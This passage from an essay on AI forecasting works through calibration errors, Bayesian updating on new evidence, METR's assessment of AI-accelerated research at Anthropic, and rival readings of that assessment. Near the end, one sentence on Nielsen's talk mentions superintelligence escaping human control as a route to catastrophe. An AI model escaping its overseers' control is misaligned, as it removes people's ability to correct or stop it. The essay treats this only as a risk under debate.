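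This is a rough judgment rather than a score, and a delay of up to threefold matters more for longer forecasts. If a company leader makes the same error about superintelligence, a forecast of two years could become six, and a forecast of ten could become thirty. People who are wrong by a factor of three about the next product could also be wrong by more about superintelligence, even if they are experts on current AI, as Simon was in his day.

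### One surprise, counted many times

Most of the forecasts that were too slow were wrong for the same reason. Language models improved faster from 2024, and the faster trend continued. A person's forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue would have done well or badly together, depending on whether they expected this or a return to the slower trend. A long list of forecasts that were too slow is therefore weaker evidence against the people who made them than it looks.

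The four AI results in the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If they were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of their separate probabilities, about 0.2 percent for the experts and 0.003 percent for the superforecasters. The experts would then have given the actual outcome about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If instead any AI good enough to win the gold medal were certain to reach the other three scores, the probability of all four would equal the probability of the gold medal, which was 8.6 percent for the experts and 2.3 percent for the superforecasters, a ratio of less than 4. The real ratio is probably between these, and nearer 4 than 65, because the same few models did well on everything.

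Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI, and think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for those dates. The agreement adds only a little support if the people behind all three were reacting to the same new products. Similarly, the early enthusiasts Simon, Minsky and Good were optimistic about the same young field in the same decade, so their mistakes are not three separate reasons to distrust enthusiasts today.

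### Ranges that were too narrow

A forecaster with a poor central estimate can still avoid being badly surprised if she admits how uncertain it is. Suppose that in December 2024 a researcher gave 2054 as the median year for AI to solve a famous problem, a wait of about 30 years. If she was two-thirds sure that the wait would be between a quarter of that length and four times it, she gave about a 2 percent chance of a solution by September 2026 (using a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If her range ran from a tenth of that length to ten times it, she gave about 11 percent. If AI did solve the problem by then, her median was equally wrong in both cases, but the second forecast was better because she gave the outcome more than five times the probability.

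The superforecasters were overconfident in this sense when they gave the gold medal a 2.3 percent chance. Even if all four AI results count as one event, the superforecasters gave that event about a one in 43 chance. One such surprise could be bad luck, but the questions covered the next few years, where superforecasters are supposed to be at their best, and concerned a technology that was already changing quickly.

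Enthusiasts can be just as overconfident. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead forecast when AI would be so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They assumed development would go as fast as technically possible. Each gave a range that left a 10 percent chance of an earlier date and a 10 percent chance of a later one.

| Forecaster | Start of range | Median | End of range |
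|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model, but Lifland's range is more than 13 times as wide. If progress stalls until 2031, Kokotajlo will have made a serious error but Lifland hardly any. The group moved its dates earlier again in November.

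Muehlhauser describes a simple way for forecasters to widen their ranges, which is to estimate the low end and the high end separately. In studies by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, ranges that people were 80 percent sure of contained the right answer only 30 to 40 percent of the time. When people estimated each end separately, which made them think of reasons for each, their ranges contained the right answer nearly 60 percent of the time, still well short of 80 percent.

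### From test scores to superintelligence

Nearly all the scorable forecasts are about the first event in Nielsen's sequence and early signs of it. Tests such as RE-Bench consist of tidy problems with quick feedback, as Epoch AI points out, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. The Navier–Stokes solution is stronger evidence than a test score because the AI had no published answer to reproduce. But a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is right, and much other intellectual work has no such check.

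Forecasts of self-improvement remain almost untested. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that machines had become able to outperform people at every task. The median researcher then gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and a 60 percent chance within thirty. Only 29 percent thought it likely that AI research done by AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. These researchers expected far slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but that doesn't mean they also underestimated the speed of an intelligence explosion, which depends on things that mathematics tests don't measure.

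The wording of a question can make its forecasts hard to interpret. LEAP has no agreed test for AGI, so it asks people to predict whether most of the panel will one day say that AGI exists. In an earlier question of this kind, panelists predicted what share of the panel would judge that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented their answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the mistake after readers objected (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

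Forecasters' longer-term views also had almost no connection with their accuracy in the 2022 tournament. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than the least accurate quarter. The tournament's next questions close in 2030, and one is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he has said so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability the experts did, so hardly anyone will have a reason to change sides.

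## How far new evidence should move each side

A skeptic and an enthusiast who learn the same fact about AI and agree about what it means should still revise their estimates by different amounts, because they started from different priors. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows how far each should move. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false.

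The commuter's prior of 0.30 that her train would be late is the same as odds of 3 to 7. In her log, it had snowed on 20 of the 30 late mornings and 10 of the 70 punctual ones, so snow was 4.67 times as likely on a late morning. This number is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

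Multiplying 3/7 by 4.67 gives 2, so her new odds are 2 to 1. That is a probability of 0.67, the same answer she got by counting snowy mornings.

Nielsen allowed that a reasonable skeptic could give human-level machines within a century (A) a probability of 0.1, and a reasonable enthusiast 0.9. Suppose both see evidence that they agree is 20 times as likely if A is going to happen as if it isn't. The skeptic's odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 0.69. The enthusiast's rise from 9:1 to 180:1, or about 0.99. The gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 30.

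| Likelihood ratio | Skeptic (was 10 percent) | Enthusiast (was 90 percent) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 (evidence against A) | 0.6 percent | 31 percent | 30 |
| 2 | 18 percent | 95 percent | 77 |
| 5 | 36 percent | 98 percent | 62 |
| 20 | 69 percent | 99 percent | 30 |
| 100 | 92 percent | 99.9 percent | 8 |

Strong evidence in either direction brings the enthusiast and the skeptic much closer together, as long as they agree on its likelihood ratio. If the enthusiast thinks the ratio is 20 and the skeptic thinks it is 2, they end up at 99 and 18 percent, slightly further apart than they began.

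The gap can also grow when both sides agree on the strength of the evidence, if the skeptic starts low enough. Nielsen's extreme estimates for the whole Singularity were 0.2 and 73 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 4 and 98 percent. The skeptic's estimate rises almost 20-fold, but she would need three independent pieces of evidence this strong in total to get above 90 percent.

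### Human-level machines

As of December 2026, AI systems are very good at intellectual work that somebody can check. They finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI agents have solved a Millennium Prize problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its AI, Claude, now writes much of it. Anthropic cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

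AI does much worse when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) used two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An AI agent was given the central question of each, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. It did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The human teams graded its papers and rejected both. The test covered only two cases, and the graders may have favored their own approach. The agent also ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out. But the result fits earlier tests described in that survey, in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks when time was short and lost to them when it was long.

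How far the skeptic should move depends on how much more likely she thinks this mixed evidence is if human-level machines are coming by 2111 than if they aren't. If she thinks it is three times as likely, she should move from 10 to 25 percent. If ten times, she should move to 53 percent. To stay at 10 percent, she would have to believe that today's AI is just as likely if human-level machines never arrive as if they are on their way.

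Nielsen set his lower limit at 0.1 because nobody had the insight to justify going much lower. Nobody has gained that insight since 2011, so his reason still holds. Some skeptics still write as if they had it. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and don't even know whether they are possible, but that if they are, we are "many, many key technical innovations away". He may be right that larger language models won't be enough. But, like Aaronson in 2008, he concludes that such a machine is far off because we don't know how to build one.

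Nielsen's reasons for the upper limit of 0.9 have weakened more. Intelligence could still depend on the unknown physical effect he allowed for, but ordinary chips now do research mathematics, so fewer abilities are left that could require it. His other reason was that civilization might collapse. One of his readers thought 0.99 was reasonable leaving that danger aside, because biologists would surely be able to grow artificial brains by 2100. Another replied that advanced civilizations are brittle and that returns from research were already diminishing.

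The danger of collapse matters less the sooner someone expects human-level machines. If civilization has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in a century, spread evenly over the years, the chance in the next ten years is about 0.5 percent. A person who thinks the machines will probably arrive within ten years can therefore defend a probability somewhat above 0.9. She should still hesitate to say 0.99, because that leaves 1 percent for all obstacles combined. The possibility that governments or companies might deliberately stop development is one such obstacle, and it has become more plausible since 2011.

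### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Until recently, arguments about self-improvement (B) had to rely on Good's reasoning and on analogies with companies such as Intel. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much more direct evidence. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power, and released and unreleased models.

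METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

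METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the acceleration illusory. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

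Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Acceleration by itself isn't evidence of self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If human researchers produced that improvement, it is only weak evidence about B. METR's 80 percent is therefore as important as its factor of two, and is less certain.

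### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after more than a year behind it. All of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather have it than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

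They reached their dates for the superhuman researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much AI speeds up research for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
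| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

These dates agree closely, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Most depend on figures about one company, Anthropic, over a short period. If its recent progress was unusual or its employees exaggerate, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

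Less than three months before METR's result, even the group's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. In August, Lifland and colleagues had written that better models and evidence made them feel "somewhat more confident". The group was too sure that progress would be slower, whereas enthusiasts like them are usually called overconfident for expecting too much too soon.

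Lifland and colleagues could have responded by doubting METR's number. Suppose a forecaster trusts the August model and thinks there is a 4 percent chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7. She also thinks METR was five times as likely to arrive at its estimate if the true speed-up was that large as if it was smaller. Her probability should then rise to only 17 percent. Even if she thinks METR was 20 times as likely to do so, her probability should reach only 45 percent, and she should still think it more likely that METR's estimate is too high. To accept 1.7 as roughly right, she has to conclude that the model never deserved much trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but came to no strong conclusions. Until they know, they have little reason to expect that the ranges they gave in November are wide enough.

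Their revisions have also kept moving earlier, although the group had promised to revise its dates in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, and in November the group moved its forecasts earlier again. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she should make the change now. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so this is only a hint that the group was reacting too slowly.

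Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the new forecasts are right about the direction but go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thinks many people were correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, so anyone who believed them should have learned much less from METR. He advises making plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

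### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind about how much they meant. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that faster AI research shows that AI can automate AI research, but not that automated research will lead to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think the obstacle is something METR did not study, such as collecting data on the many kinds of work unrelated to AI.

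A skeptic's reasons for doubting B show how much this matters. Suppose she gives B a 10 percent chance, the lowest figure Nielsen allowed. She could put the other 90 percent on the view that AI can't speed up AI research much, or on the view that it can but the gains will stop before machines far exceed people. Suppose also that METR had a 50 percent chance of finding what it did if AI can speed up research, and a 5 percent chance if it can't.

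| Why she doubts B | Her probability for B after METR's report |
|---|---|
| AI can't speed up research much (90 percent) | 53 percent |
| Each reason equally (45 percent each) | 17 percent |
| AI can speed up research, but the gains will stop (90 percent) | 10 percent |

A skeptic in the bottom row can accept all of METR's report and still have no reason to change her view. She would have to revise it if automated research produced large gains at tasks unlike research. A skeptic in the top row was relying on something that METR found to be false, and should change her mind. Thorstad and Naam each gave both kinds of reasons, so it would help if skeptics said how much weight they put on each kind.

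Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. Tadepalli calculates, using a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. He thinks growth above the usual rate is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers became more productive would be foolish not to give them more computers. If the two effects multiply, METR's factor of two leaves 1.6 for AI and any other causes, and its lower figure of 1.4 leaves 1.13.

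He also questions Anthropic employees' claims, made in informal polls on the company's chat system, that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli had relied on them in his explainer, using a more cautious figure of 7. He later worked out that if 7 were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, these answers imply that the latest AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

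That is probably too low, as he accepts. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was already useful, so the researchers' answers leave out whatever it contributed. But people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Tadepalli uses himself as an example. He wrote his explainer in eight hours instead of a full working week and could truthfully have reported a fivefold gain, although most of his work hadn't sped up nearly that much.

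He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its competitors on public tests, even though people had assumed its researchers had weaker AI to help them. If such help were decisive, the laboratories with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. This is moderate evidence at best, because nobody outside the companies knows how their unreleased models compare.

Tadepalli's strongest point is that faster research at a lab is not yet an intelligence explosion. His arguments about what caused the speed-up are grounds for lowering METR's estimate, but not to a negligible level. Before 2026, a skeptic could say that nobody had seen AI noticeably accelerate its own development. The dispute is now about how large the effect is and how far it can go.

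### How fast the world would change

METR's report is not evidence about whether superintelligent machines would transform the world (C). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society is transformed will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by progress in AI.

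Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Many enthusiasts say that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and critics answer that new drugs need clinical trials, which take years. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test, an AI that discovered it instantly would save only a fifth of the time. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle but don't think the discussion should end there. People can also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently.

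This is a strong reason to doubt that the world will be unrecognizable in 2030, but a much weaker reason to give C a low probability by 2111, because organizations would have most of a century to adapt. The skeptics who told Nielsen that faster discoveries would change little could be right about the first decade after superintelligence but wrong about the five decades after that.

AI's slow effect on the economy so far is also weak evidence about C, which assumes that superintelligence already exists. Companies have been slow to reorganize around AI that still needs supervision. A machine that could run a company by itself might not have to wait for them to reorganize, although when testing a drug it would still have to wait for patients to respond.

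In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the blogger and economist Noah Smith (2026) writes that he has grown skeptical of AI safety discussions that center on whether one is near, and wonders whether they focus on the wrong event. If AI can transform the world without an intelligence explosion, as one of Nielsen's readers argued in 2011, evidence against B shouldn't reassure people much about the consequences.

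Nielsen has since written mainly about the dangers of superintelligence. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), he wrote that he had meant to spend a few weeks deciding what he thought about the risk of extinction, but it took several months. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), a talk on why experts disagree so strongly about that risk, he argued that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. Many people find it implausible that a machine would escape human control, and he thinks this has led them to dismiss the danger as a whole, which mistakenly treats one route to an outcome as the only one. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) is about how to navigate the risks wisely, and opens with the 1954 hydrogen bomb that was far more powerful than its designers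 had predicted.

### Mistakes in reading the evidence

Skeptics move the goalposts when they say that a task requires human-level intelligence and then, once a machine does it, decide that it never required much intelligence. In terms of Bayes' rule, they change the likelihood ratio after seeing the evidence. Suppose that in 2022 a skeptic was 90 percent sure that human-level machines would not arrive this century, and gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, as the median superforecaster did. Her estimates imply that the medal had at most about a 2.6 percent chance in a world without human-level machines, since 0.9 × 2.6 percent is about 2.3 percent. She can't now say that she would have expected the medal in such a world.

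She may still have a fair reply. She could have thought that a medal by 2025 was also unlikely if human-level machines arrive in 2090, in which case the ratio is modest. She might also have discovered that the Olympiad measures less than she believed, which would be a reason to change her mind about the test, as long as she would have done the same if AI had failed it.

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they count every advance as confirmation and every disappointment as a delay. If success on a test would raise a person's estimate, failure has to lower it. Suppose she gives superintelligence by 2040 a 60 percent chance and thinks the next model has a 75 percent chance of passing some difficult test. If a pass would raise her estimate to 65 percent, a failure should lower it to 45, because the average of the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, has to equal the 60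 percent she started with. The advances that enthusiasts confidently expect should therefore move them little.

Skeptics can be just as quick to claim support. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some saw it as a victory for the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had proposed that view, replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these readers might not have understood it. Their argument was about how slowly society absorbs a technology, so the strength or weakness of one model is little evidence either way.

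People on either side can overreact to a single result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several possible causes of an earlier jump in Anthropic's test scores. Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind on that measure, or it might have made an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't repeat. Its models might have learned general skills that help with many tasks, or AI might have made its researchers much more productive. Only the last would be self-improvement, and Todd didn't think it was the explanation. He also noted that one new point should barely change the best estimate of a noisy trend. METR's later report deserves more weight than that jump because it covers a year of data and checks some of these alternatives, though it is still about one company.

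Readers can also easily count METR's report more than once. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and many other people revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Someone who updates on METR's findings and then on each of these revisions is counting some of the same evidence again. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, a skeptic at 10 percent should move to 36 percent, but counting it twice would move her to 74 percent.
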